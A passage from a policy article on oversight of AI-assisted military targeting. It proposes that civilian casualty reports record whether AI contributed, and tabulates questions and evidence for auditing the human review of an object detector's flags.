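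The annual report on civilian casualties has a similar gap, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to state whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement. This modest change would oblige commands to keep the records that were apparently missing for Iraq.

### Questions for an overseer

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The questions below are narrower and concern the review itself. Someone with the right clearance could ask them about any programme that offers human review as its safeguard.

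| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many false flags do reviewers accept, and how many right ones do they reject? | Results on seeded images from the current detector and region, with the number of seeds |
| What result would make the unit add reviewers or stop? | A written limit, dated before the results, and what happened when the unit reached it |
| Do reviewers have time to look? | The distribution of times per decision, by hour of shift, and the number of people on duty |
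| Would another reviewer decide the same way? | Blind second reviews of randomly chosen decisions, corrected for chance agreement |
| What does the detector miss? | Its recall on objects found by other means or placed in exercises, and how the unit chose the unflagged images it opened |
| What was really there? | Follow-up images of randomly chosen accepted and rejected flags |
| Can the agency reconstruct a decision? | The full record of one past decision that the overseer picks |
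| Where do the training labels come from? | The source of each label, and a test set labelled by people who never saw the detector's boxes |
| What have the users practised? | The course syllabus and each user's latest score on the detector's real mistakes |
| Who checks the programme's own figures? | The latest report from an office outside the chain of command, and that office's current staffing |
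| Did AI contribute to a strike that harmed civilians? | The detection and review records for that strike, including who accepted the flag and what they saw |
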